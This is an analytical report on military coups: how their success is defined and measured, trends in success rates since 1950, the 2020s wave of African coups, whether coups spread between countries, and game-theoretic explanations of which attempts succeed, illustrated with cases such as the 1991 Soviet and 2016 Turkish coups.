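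The case also shows why the seven-day rule does not work for self-coups. Yoon was still president a week after he declared martial law, so the rule would count his attempt as a success. But the Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the impeachment on 4 April 2025.

Researchers instead have to know what the leader wanted, which is the difficulty Powell and Thyne adopted the seven-day rule to avoid. Yoon's case is easy to classify because martial law collapsed quickly. Bukele's is harder because he failed to force an immediate vote but kept his office and the army's support.

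### What if power had to last a month or a year?

The seven-day rule is a low bar for ordinary coups. Powell and Thyne's published file lists each attempt only as a success or a failure, so a researcher who wanted a longer threshold would have to look up how long the new rulers lasted in each of the 245 successful cases.

Without those dates, one can still calculate how many successes would have to become failures to change the overall picture:

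| Successes that become failures | Remaining successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 49.9% |
| 12 | 233 | 47.5% |
| 25 | 220 | 44.8% |
| 49 | 196 | 39.9% |
| 82 | 163 | 33.2% |

About one in five successful coups would have to fail the longer test to bring the rate down to 40%.

Marshall and Marshall, who use a one-month rule, count 225 successful coups from 1946 to 2017, close to the 227 in Powell and Thyne's original dataset for 1950 to 2010. Their total is similar even though it covers eleven more years, so their rules are probably somewhat stricter overall. But they also leave out very small countries and cases such as Honduras, so the totals do not show how many coups the one-month rule alone excludes.

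Whether a coup counts as a success can depend on whether the new leader must hold power for a week or a month. Marshall's older list in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* records a successful coup in Benin on 29 November 1965 that brought Tairou Congacou to power. The army replaced him on 22 December, about three weeks later, so he lasted long enough to pass a seven-day test but not a one-month test. In their later codebook, Marshall and Marshall classify the fall of Congacou's predecessor as a forced resignation instead of a coup, which avoids the problem.

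A one-year threshold would exclude more cases. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and lost it in another coup that September. His coup meets the one-week and one-month thresholds for success but would not meet a one-year threshold.

A long threshold could also mean counting a voluntary handover as a failure. In Guinea-Bissau in 1999, for example, General Ansumane Mané drove President João Bernardo Vieira from power and quickly stepped aside for a transitional civilian government. Marshall and Marshall, however, do not count this as a coup.

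Requiring leaders to hold power for longer before a coup counts as a success would probably widen the gap between ordinary coups and self-coups. In *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a chapter of the same thesis, Zhu found that leaders who took power in coups tended to lose it sooner than incumbents who had extended their rule.

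## Has the success rate changed since 1950?

Coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s, but the share that succeed shows no clear long-term trend. In Powell and Thyne's data up to 2010, attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. The success rate peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, fell until about 2000, and then rose. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, which is as many successful coups as there were in 1963 alone.

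The Colpus dataset shows a similar pattern. Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, give its worldwide totals for four periods:

| Period | Attempts | Attempts per year | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1989 | 355 | 11.1 | 183 | 51.5% | 46–57% |
| 1990–2001 | 82 | 6.8 | 32 | 39.0% | 29–50% |
| 2002–2019 | 52 | 2.9 | 27 | 51.9% | 39–65% |
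| 2020–2022 | 12 | 4.0 | 8 | 66.7% | 39–86% |

Attempts per year fell by about three quarters between the first period and the third. Attempts per country fell even more, because the number of independent countries grew. From 2002 to 2019 there were about 1.5 attempts per year for every 100 countries. The average since 1950 is about 4, according to *Coups and regimes*, a study based on Powell and Thyne's data.

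The success rate changed much less. If it had been the same in all four periods, chance would produce differences at least this large about 13% of the time. The best evidence of a real change is the low rate in 1990–2001. Comparing it only with 1958–1989 gives p ≈ 0.04, but this overstates the evidence because 1990–2001 was singled out as the most unusual period after looking at all four.

Some of the drop could also come from better reporting of failed coups, but that can't explain why the rate rose again after 2001.

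### Are coups becoming more or less successful?

Journalists have drawn opposite conclusions about the success rate. In 2023, GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* reported that coup attempts had become "both less common and less successful", while VOA's *Coups in Africa* described coups around the world as less frequent but more effective.

VOA supports its claim with figures by decade from Powell and Thyne's data. These figures cover only Africa, although the accompanying text is about the whole world. They add up to 220 attempts and 109 successes, the African totals given elsewhere in the article.

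| Decade | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 3 | 50.0% |
| 1960s | 41 | 25 | 61.0% |
| 1970s | 42 | 18 | 42.9% |
| 1980s | 39 | 22 | 56.4% |
| 1990s | 39 | 16 | 41.0% |
| 2000s | 22 | 8 | 36.4% |
| 2010s | 17 | 8 | 47.1% |
| 2020–2023 | 14 | 9 | 64.3% |

The African success rate has gone up and down, and the latest rate is only slightly higher than in the 1960s. With so few attempts per decade, differences this large would appear about 37% of the time even if the underlying rate never changed.

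Worldwide, Powell and Thyne's totals suggest that the success rate has stayed near one half. Their original list ended in 2010, and Qi's count through 2023 has 34 more attempts and 18 more successes. That gives a success rate of 53% since 2010, but this is approximate because Powell and Thyne have also revised some older entries.

Using Marshall and Marshall's list, Pew Research Center (2017) found a different result: only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010 had succeeded, compared with well over half from 1946 to 1969. The 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 24 attempts is 12% to 45%, which excludes 50%.

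But the success rate in that dataset is lower overall. Pew counts 328 failures and the 225 successes, a success rate of 40.7% for the whole period, which is well within the interval for the 2010s. Marshall and Marshall also have fewer recent successes than Powell and Thyne. VOA's list of deposed leaders, which draws on Powell and Thyne's data, has seven African cases between 2010 and November 2017, one more than Pew counts for the whole world. Two of the seven are Hosni Mubarak of Egypt in 2011 and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso in 2014. Both left office during mass protests, so Marshall and Marshall may have classified their departures as forced resignations.

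### Why did attempts become rarer?

One common explanation is the end of the Cold War. Jonathan Powell told VOA that during the Cold War there was effectively an unwritten rule that whoever controlled the capital was the legitimate government. The United States and the Soviet Union also had reasons to back coups against governments they disliked. Once their rivalry ended, Western donors were freer to make aid depend on democratic reform.

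The timing fits this explanation better outside Africa than within it. In Chin and Kirkpatrick's figures, attempts in the rest of the world fell from 7.1 per year in 1958–1989 to 3.1 in 1990–2001. In Africa they barely fell, from 4.0 to 3.8, and dropped to 2.0 only in 2002–2019. The end of the Cold War may have had opposing effects in Africa. It reduced foreign support for coups, but it also helped bring down entrenched dictatorships, and the new governments were often fragile.

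A second explanation is that countries have become richer. In 2020–2022, no country with a GDP per person above $6,000 had a coup attempt, while nearly 15% of poorer countries did. Powell also pointed to the world economy when asked why coups had declined (Taylor 2016, *Map*). Because wealth changes slowly, it explains a decline over decades better than the sudden rise after 2020. Chin and Kirkpatrick say researchers still debate how much poverty matters. Poverty seems to predict coups that change the whole regime, but not those that only replace one member of a ruling group with another.

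Democracy might also reduce coups, partly by replacing military governments, which face attempts far more often than other kinds. According to *Coups and regimes*, military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years (one country observed for one year) but more than 22% of coups. This doesn't prove that military rule causes coups, since a country with a divided, politically ambitious army is likely to have both.

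New democracies may have little protection against coups. Chin and Kirkpatrick report that young democracies with poorly funded armies are much more likely to face coups than long-established ones. In Africa, most coup attempts from 2020 to 2022 were against democratic or provisional governments, which was not true of any earlier period.

Finally, other governments began to punish coups. The African Union, founded in 2002, has suspended nearly every member whose government fell to a coup since 2003, and it imposed sanctions in 73% of cases, according to research that Chin and Kirkpatrick cite. This fits the drop in African attempts after 2001. Penalties could deter coups without lowering the success rate if plotters wait for better odds.

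Penalties rarely undo a coup once it has succeeded. After soldiers took power in Niger in 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but the junta stayed in power. Powell told VOA that successful reversals usually happen within about a week. Sierra Leone is an exception. ECOWAS restored the elected government there nine months after a 1997 coup, but ECOWAS already had a large peacekeeping force in the country.

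### The wave since 2020

Africa had no coup attempts in 2018, and by the end of that year fewer than 2% of its countries had experienced one in the previous two years. By the end of 2022 the figure was 13%, the highest in two decades but less than half the 1960s peak of nearly 30%.

In Index on Censorship's *Africa's appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025), Powell counts 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023, of which 8 succeeded. The following table adds Mali's coup in August 2020 and the four attempts from 2025 and 2026:

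| Year | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali | – |
| 2021 | Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan | Niger, Sudan |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (twice) | Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe |
| 2023 | Niger, Gabon | Sudan |
| 2025 | Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau | Benin |
| 2026 | – | Niger |

Of these 18 attempts, 11 succeeded (61%). Some reports also mention a failed coup in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2024. An exiled politician led that attack, so it may not meet Powell and Thyne's requirement that the perpetrators belong to the state. Including it would lower the rate to 58%.

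Madagascar's coup in October 2025 followed weeks of youth-led protests over water and power cuts. UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) describes how CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel and administration, sided with the protesters on 11 October. President Andry Rajoelina left the country. The National Assembly began to impeach him, and the constitutional court declared the presidency vacant. CAPSAT then announced that it was taking power, and its leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became interim president on 17 October.

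The new authorities cite the court's decision as evidence that the transition was legal, in which case it would not count as a coup. But the African Union judged it an unconstitutional change of government, and the president fled only after part of the army had turned against him.

**Guinea-Bissau.** Officers detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló on 26 November 2025, the day before presidential election results were due. The new ruler, General Horta N'tam, promised to hand power to civilians after a year. A year later the junta was still in power and was repressing political parties, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026).

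On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior officers, then announced on state television that they had removed him. Loyal troops regained control the same day with Nigerian air support and French intelligence, according to International IDEA's *Benin* (2025). The authorities arrested at least 14 people, but the suspected leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, escaped.

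UNDP says the coup attempt failed partly because of Benin's stronger institutions, such as its more trusted courts. Foreign military help explains the failure more directly, although a president with less support at home might not have lasted long enough to receive it.

Foreign forces also helped Niger's government during the coup attempt of 29 August 2026. A security source quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) said that the presidential guard drove the attackers back from the palace. A diplomatic source said that the guard then retook the air base with Russian help, and that several rebelling soldiers died. There seem to have been no further coup attempts by early December 2026.

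Several published counts of this wave are confusing. UNDP correctly counts 11 successful coups in nine African countries since 2020, but it swaps the figures for Mali, which had two, and Sudan, which had one. ADF Magazine reports takeovers in 11 countries but names only nine, so 11 is probably the number of coups. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa coups* counts ten in five years, which matches the table if the five years began after Mali's coup in August 2020.

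### Does the wave show that the success rate is now above one half?

Eight successes in 13 attempts is a rate of 61.5%, but that is too few attempts to show that the underlying rate is above one half. To see why, suppose each attempt had a 50% chance of success. With 13 attempts, the standard error would be

√(0.5 × 0.5/13) ≈ 0.139,

or 13.9 percentage points. A result within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, or about 27 points either way, would not be surprising. The observed rate is only 11.5 points above 50%.

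Repeating this check for every possible underlying rate gives a 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simpler formula used earlier for the world total. The same method applied to the 12 successes in 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 also gives an interval that includes one half:

| Attempts | Success rate | 95% interval | Chance of at least this many successes if the true rate is 50% |
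|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 13 (Africa, 2021–2023) | 61.5% | 36–82% | 29% |
| 12 of 18 (world, 2003–2010) | 66.7% | 44–84% | 12% |

The 12% figure makes the earlier streak look more surprising than it was. Powell and Thyne noticed the rise after plotting the data, and the count's starting date favors a high rate. VOA's list of deposed African leaders has no entries between December 1999 and March 2003, and three in 2003. A count starting in 2000 would have included more failures.

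If the success rate stayed at 61.5%, about 73 attempts would be needed for the interval to exclude 50%. At Africa's pace from 2021 to 2023, that many attempts would take about 17 years.

Three of the 13 cases also may not belong in the count. In Chad, officers installed Mahamat Déby after rebels killed his father, the president, so there was arguably no sitting executive to unseat. The failed attempt in Sudan in 2023 was a paramilitary attack that started a civil war. In São Tomé and Príncipe, a former prime minister accused the government of inventing the 2022 coup attempt to justify a crackdown. Leaving out all three gives 7 successes in 10 attempts, a higher rate but an even wider interval.

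### Do successful coups encourage others?

Many commentators described the recent coups as contagious. A successful coup might encourage soldiers in other countries by showing them that it can be done and that the penalties are bearable. In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of an "epidemic" of coups and said that some military leaders felt they could act with total impunity.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Paul-Henri Damiba, who seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, had studied at a military school in Paris with Mamady Doumbouya, who had taken power in Guinea four months earlier. Chin and Kirkpatrick think it is plausible that Doumbouya's example inspired Damiba, but they know of no direct communication between the two before Damiba's coup.

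Timing alone is weak evidence that coups in one country influence those in another. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) called two coups and one foiled coup within eight weeks in late 2025 a new dimension even for Africa. But Africa has had about 2.6 attempts per year since 2020. If they happened independently at that rate, one would expect three within eight weeks about once every six years, so such a cluster is not very surprising.

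Coups can also cluster because neighboring countries have similar problems. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are all poor, and all three faced worsening insurgencies before their recent coups. Researchers whose statistical models leave out such similarities could mistake the clustering for imitation.

Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious* summarizes statistical studies that disagree about whether coups spread between countries. In 1975, Richard Li and William Thompson found that a coup in one country made coups elsewhere more likely. James Lutz and Tormod Lunde found the same among neighboring countries in Africa. But Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, who studied 106 years of Latin American history, found that a coup made one in a neighboring country less likely. Perhaps governments took precautions after a neighboring government was overthrown.

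*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) argues that earlier methods could not separate imitation from clustering and shared shocks. It used extreme bounds analysis, which tests whether a relationship holds after controlling for many combinations of other factors, and found no relationship between recent coups in one country and later coups in others.

They also give a theoretical reason to doubt contagion. Protests spread partly because ordinary people see large crowds elsewhere and decide to join in, but a coup depends on a small group of insiders. A colonel in Niger who watches a coup in Guinea learns little about whether his own presidential guard will resist. He might learn more about how other governments will react, though, so this argument does not rule out every kind of imitation.

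International tolerance could therefore matter even if coups are not directly contagious. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), attributes the cluster of attempts to coincidence among countries already prone to coups, but he thinks international norms against coups have weakened. Chin and Kirkpatrick are less sure that tolerance matters. Military rulers entrenched themselves in Thailand after 2014 and in Myanmar after 2021, and Asian regional organizations oppose coups less firmly than African ones do, yet Asia had no similar wave.

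A country's own history of coup attempts is a better predictor of new attempts than coups in neighboring countries. Of the 33 countries that had an attempt in the 15 years before 2020, seven had another between 2020 and October 2022. Of the other 162 countries, only Myanmar had one in that period, and São Tomé and Príncipe had one in November 2022.

If coups do spread, the effect on the success rate is unclear. Imitators might learn from a successful coup, or they might copy it in a country where conditions are less favorable. Either way, the attempts would not be independent, so the confidence intervals above would be too narrow.

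## Which attempts succeed?

Coup plotters rarely command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army, so they need other soldiers to join them or at least stay in their barracks. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most of these soldiers care more about being on the winning side than about who governs. If he is right, plotters win by convincing the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded.

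Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 (50.5%) succeeded. He also used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

Singh's theory competes with two older ones. One treats a coup as a battle that the more competent side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) associates this view with Edward Luttwak and his handbook on coups. The other treats a coup as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh's objection to the battle theory is that both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually surrender or flee once they start to lose. He also reports that most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, which counts against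 the election theory.

Such interviews are imperfect evidence, since an officer who joined the winners may prefer to say that he wanted to avoid bloodshed. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes coup makers who told him, very convincingly, that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He then found out that they had been plotting or considering a coup for years.

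### Why soldiers back the likely winner

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each actor wants to end up on the side that most others choose. He uses a version called the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Similarly, officers in a coup want to avoid fighting each other but prefer different governments.

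Suppose officer A would like the coup to succeed and officer B would like the government to survive. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs the government** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the officers choose different sides, their units fight and both get nothing. If they choose the same side, neither wants to switch, so the game has two stable outcomes. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

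Let *p* be the chance, in B's judgment, that A will back the coup. B expects a payoff of *p* from joining and 3(1 − *p*) from staying loyal, so B joins if *p* is above 3/4. By the same reasoning, A backs the coup if he thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that B will. A plotter who wants B's help only needs to make B more than 75% sure that A is joining, not change B's politics.

This explains how a popular coup can fail and an unpopular one can succeed. Even if both officers had B's preferences, they would both join the coup if each were more than 75% sure that the other would.

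A real army has many officers, and some can stay out of the fight. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models this case. A coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least as large as the regime's strength, θ. A regime with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone does. In between, the result depends on how many join.

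Someone who joins gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, while someone who stays out gets nothing. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success, *P*, satisfies

*P* × *b* > (1 − *P*) × *k*, or *P* > *k*/(*b* + *k*).

If success is worth twice what failure costs, people join when they think the chance of success is above one third.

Baker and colleagues assume that nobody knows θ exactly and that each person has a slightly different estimate of it. Each person then joins only if the regime looks weak enough. When the estimates are very accurate, the regime falls if θ is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). In the example, a regime survives if it could withstand an attack by two thirds of the potential participants, and falls otherwise.

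The uncertainty thus leaves the model with one stable outcome instead of two. But people may not behave as the model predicts. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to its predictions about which outcome people settle on.

Soldiers may also have reasons to take sides. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that undecided officers commit early because the winners purge the losers. A reputation for savagery can therefore help plotters recruit. But purges also hurt the winners, so a junta that is feared too much is no longer worth joining.

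### How plotters make victory look certain

Singh calls creating this impression "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book. Plotters usually do this by seizing the main radio or television station and announcing that the coup has already succeeded. Singh thinks they should claim that the whole military supports them and that any resistance is minor, rather than waste airtime on their grievances.

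Every officer who hears a broadcast knows that the other officers have heard it too, which game theorists call common knowledge. If B learns from a private message that the coup is winning, he still doesn't know what A believes. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh makes a similar point about Twitter, which spreads information quickly but privately.

The speaker matters as well. A general who shows his face on television risks his life if the coup fails, so viewers infer that he expects to win, which they can't infer from an anonymous statement. Governments can use the same method. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup attempt, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

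Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that messages matter this much. Singh writes that a 1967 attempt in Ghana came close to succeeding because the plotters controlled information and discouraged senior officers from resisting. But loyal mid-level officers ended the attempt by arresting the plotters, which seems to show that loyalty mattered more than messaging. Rabinowitz also suggests that plotters may fail to convince people because the government is popular, in which case the weak message is only a symptom of that popularity.

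### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The Soviet coup is a good test of Singh's theory because the plotters seemed to have every material advantage. They included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, and according to Rabinowitz all high-level officers supported them. They detained President Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, stayed free and made the Russian parliament building his headquarters.

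According to Singh's explanation, as Orbach summarizes it, Yeltsin and his allies then spread misinformation. They told the public, the army and other politicians that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt their own troops. Almost certain that the soldiers would disobey, they canceled an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterward.

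The battle theory does not easily explain this, because the stronger side gave up before the decisive fight. The payoff table easily explains it, because even officer A, who wants the coup to succeed, abandons it once he thinks there is less than a 1/4 chance that B will back it. So Yeltsin did not have to persuade any general that the coup was wrong.

But the plotters were not entirely misinformed, because they were right to doubt at least some of their troops. They assigned two KGB special forces units, Alpha and Vympel, to storm the parliament, but the commanders balked and the units did not move. It is less clear why the commanders balked. If they were unwilling to kill the civilians outside the building, the coup failed partly because of what soldiers wanted. If they thought the plotters were losing, their refusal fits Singh's theory.

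### Do coups by senior officers succeed more often?

Singh found that coups with higher-ranking leaders are more likely to succeed, and he attributes this to those leaders' greater ability to make victory look certain. He divides coups into those from the top, which usually involve generals; those from the middle, led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels; and those from the bottom, led by captains, junior officers and enlisted men.

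The clearest figures come from *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021), which identifies the leaders of 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It separates "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership, from "combat officers", who do not. Elite officers include defense ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for ten days.

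| Leaders | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

The overall success rate of about one half is thus an average of two very different rates. Someone who knows who is leading an attempt should put its chance of success much higher or lower than 50%.

This division does not exactly match rank. Albrecht and colleagues count 49 combat-officer coups that included a general and 40 elite-officer coups that did not. They class Egypt's 1952 coup as a combat-officer coup, although General Naguib took part, because its leader, Colonel Nasser, was a political outsider. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed Naguib aside in 1954, but he belonged to the ruling junta, so they count that as an elite-officer coup.

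The choice of definition changes the proportions considerably. Albrecht and colleagues call 60% of attempts combat-officer coups. In Singh's data, 42% of attempts came from the middle and bottom ranks. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, who classify leaders as junior, mid-ranking or senior, found that senior officers were the largest group.

Leadership also seems to explain why success rates differ between regions. The next table shows what each region's rate would be if elite and combat officers succeeded there exactly as often as they do worldwide:

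| Region | Attempts | By combat officers | Expected success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 45.3% | 45.9% |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 48.0% | 26.7% |

The expected and actual success rates are within two percentage points of each other in every region except Europe, which has had only 15 attempts. Asia has the highest success rate and is the only region where elite officers lead most attempts. The regional differences are so small that they could be due to chance, so the close match may be partly luck, but it leaves little for culture or geography to explain.

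Since 2000, combat officers have led a slightly larger share of attempts, 36 of 54. At the worldwide rates, this would lower the expected success rate only from 48% to about 45%.

### Credibility or firepower?

Sutton objects that senior officers might win because they have more force, which would support the battle theory. He notes that Singh's statistical case rests on only two factors, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country, and thinks both could be explained in other ways.

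The best reply is that majors and colonels, not generals, usually command fighting units directly, so if firepower decided coups, we would expect the middle ranks to do best. Capozza also reports that success is highest for the actors with the least firepower. But a general can order colonels to move their troops, and some will obey out of habit. That involves both hard and soft power, and we can't separate the two using success rates alone.

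The other factor is a country's history of coups. Singh argues that officers who remember a successful coup expect the next one to succeed, expect their colleagues to think so too, and worry less that it will lead to a civil war. Rabinowitz is not convinced, because officers can easily blame an earlier failed coup on its leaders' incompetence.

A simpler explanation is that some countries have weak governments, which fall repeatedly. Singh's models partly address this with fixed effects, which compare attempts within the same country and so remove permanent differences between countries. But they can't remove the effect of a weakness that lasts twenty years and then disappears.

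### Does ideology matter?

Singh's theory gives little weight to soldiers' political beliefs. Orbach, a historian, objects that Singh's sample begins in 1950 and that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana. He offers two earlier failed coups as counterexamples.

On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. At first, the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and that afternoon Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Even supporters of the plot began to desert. This fits Singh's theory well, but Orbach argues that both sides had assumed from the start that soldiers would never follow the plotters while Hitler lived, because the soldiers admired him.

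The other case is Japan in February 1936, when junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt in Tokyo. They assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of the city center. Senior generals were divided, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and the revolt was over within three days.

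These cases require only a small change to Singh's theory. Officers can still be trying to join the winning side when ideology determines which side they expect to win. In Japan, an officer with no strong feelings about the emperor would have known that most of his colleagues would obey him. But Orbach does refute the stronger claim that ideology makes no difference, since the same order from an ordinary politician would probably have had much less effect.

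### Violence

The Colpus dataset now lists 601 coup attempts since 1946, of which 299 (49.8%) succeeded. *Madagascar's military power grab shows Africa's coup problem isn't restricted to Sahel* (Telangana Today, 2025), by the team behind the dataset, gives success rates by level of violence. Attempts in which nobody threatens force succeed 85% of the time, while those that escalate to the level of a civil war, with more than 1,000 deaths, succeed less than 40% of the time.

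The researchers say that coups without threats of force usually occur when the security forces remain united under their senior commanders, so there is nobody to fight. Singh likewise treats violence as a sign that plotters are weak and need force to compensate. Plotters who use violence therefore do not necessarily lose because of it.

Violent coups could fail more often even if violence doesn't cause failure. Suppose that in 50 attempts the army is united behind the plotters, nobody resists, and 43 succeed. In another 50, the army splits, fighting breaks out, and 19 succeed. These made-up numbers give success rates of 86% for peaceful coups and 38% for violent ones, close to the real figures, even if the fighting didn't change any of the outcomes.

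### Capturing the leader

Handbooks for coup plotters advise them to capture the head of government. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) tested this advice with data on what happened to leaders during coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Attempts in which the plotters captured the leader were significantly more likely to succeed.

A captured president cannot rally loyal troops or appear on television, so capture could easily help plotters. But capture could also result from their success, because bodyguards who decide that the coup will win may hand the president over.

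Capturing the leader doesn't guarantee success either. The Soviet plotters held Gorbachev, but Yeltsin was free and could organize the resistance, and the coup failed. Venezuelan officers removed Hugo Chávez in 2002 but could not keep him out of office.

### The capital and the crowd

Colpus's researchers also say that coups are more likely to succeed if they begin in the capital and attract mass support, and more likely to fail if they begin elsewhere or provoke mass protests. They don't give separate success rates for these conditions.

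Plotters in the capital have an advantage because the president, the main broadcasters and the most visible symbols of power are usually there. Singh notes that a parliament building has no tactical value, but holding it suggests that the plotters are in charge. Senior officers are also more likely to be posted in the capital, so part of the apparent advantage may come from the plotters' rank rather than their location.

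Researchers disagree more about protests. Singh thinks street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding, and that civilians matter mainly when they influence officers. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug* gives civilians a larger role. They have taken up arms alongside soldiers, organized demonstrations in favor of a coup, and run parts of the government for a new junta.

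Protests against the government may appear to help coups succeed partly because of the kind of officers who respond to them. Koehler and Albrecht, in *Revolutions and the Military*, found that coups after mass uprisings tend to be conservative interventions by military leaders who want to remove an unpopular ruler but preserve the regime. Coups by elite officers succeed about three quarters of the time anyway.

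The best-known case of protest against a coup is Turkey in 2016. The coup attempt began at about 10 p.m. on 15 July (Esen and Gumuscu 2017). Fighter jets flew over Ankara, and tanks blocked the bridges between the European and Asian sides of Istanbul. Soldiers raided several targets at once, including the military's headquarters, and took over the state broadcaster. But they failed to kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who addressed the nation on CNN Türk through an aide's iPhone. Angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed.

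Orbach argues that this undermines two of Singh's claims. The plotters made their broadcast and still lost, because a modern country has too many channels for anyone to control, and civilian resistance played a large part in their defeat. Finkel (2016), in *Turkey is vulnerable post-putsch*, also says that popular anger forced the plotters to retreat.

Singh, however, calls the coup a textbook failure. The plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, so nobody knew which generals, if any, were behind it. They shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had used it.

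Both explanations fit the events, and Finkel mentions a third, that part of the military never joined the coup and the police stayed loyal. The security forces were probably divided before the crowds came out, and that division may have been enough to defeat the coup. The protests could still have mattered by showing undecided officers that the plotters were not in control.

### Are these causes or symptoms?

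A coup that is going well tends to be peaceful. Its leaders capture the president, hold the television station and attract cheering crowds. The features associated with successful coups could therefore be little more than signs that a coup is already succeeding.

This objection is strong for violence, leader capture and protest, which all develop during the attempt. It is much weaker for factors settled before the attempt starts, such as the coup leaders' official posts, because the course of the attempt can't affect them.

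A coup's success could still distort the record of who led it. If a senior general joins a winning coup late and takes charge, researchers may record him as its leader from the start. If combat officers really led 20 of the 146 successful coups attributed to elite officers, the success rates would be 73.7% for elite officers and 33.7% for combat officers. For the two rates to be equal, researchers would have to have misidentified the leaders of about 104 of the 146, which is hard to believe.

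A different reply is that a coup may be a coordination game, in which officers join because others have joined. If so, an early capture or a confident broadcast can change the outcome even if it was partly luck. Colpus's researchers describe coups this way. In a typical attempt, much of the military stays neutral at first, then joins the plotters if they seem to be winning and opposes them if they seem to be losing.

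The strongest evidence for this comes from cases in which information changed but the forces did not. Yeltsin's description of the plotters as decrepit did not add tank divisions to his side, and Juan Carlos's broadcast did not give the Spanish government new troops. But such cases are few, and historians chose them because they were striking. A better test would record, hour by hour, when each unit chose a side and what its commander knew at the time. Capturing the president would look like a cause of a coup's success if most units declared their support only afterward, and more like a sign of support the plotters already had if most had declared it before.

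Capable plotters may also wait for favorable conditions, which makes it harder to learn from the attempts that actually happen.

### Counterbalancing

Rulers can try to deter coups or to defeat them, and a defense that does one may not do the other. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish how desirable a coup is from how feasible it is. In their model, plotters launch an attempt whenever success would be worth something to them, so making a coup harder does not reduce the number of attempts. This assumption is too extreme, since real plotters also consider their chances, but it shows why we need separate evidence on how often coups are attempted and how often they succeed.

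One common defense is counterbalancing, which means keeping rival armed forces outside the regular army, such as militarized police or national guards, so that each can block a coup by another. Counterbalancing makes coordination harder because plotters have to win over several organizations with separate commanders.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* summarizes the political scientist Erica De Bruin's study of 16 coup attempts, of which 12 failed. She found that "commitment problems" explained the outcomes much better than coordination problems. A new junta would see the rival force as a threat and might disband it. The plotters can promise not to, but the force's commander has little reason to believe them.

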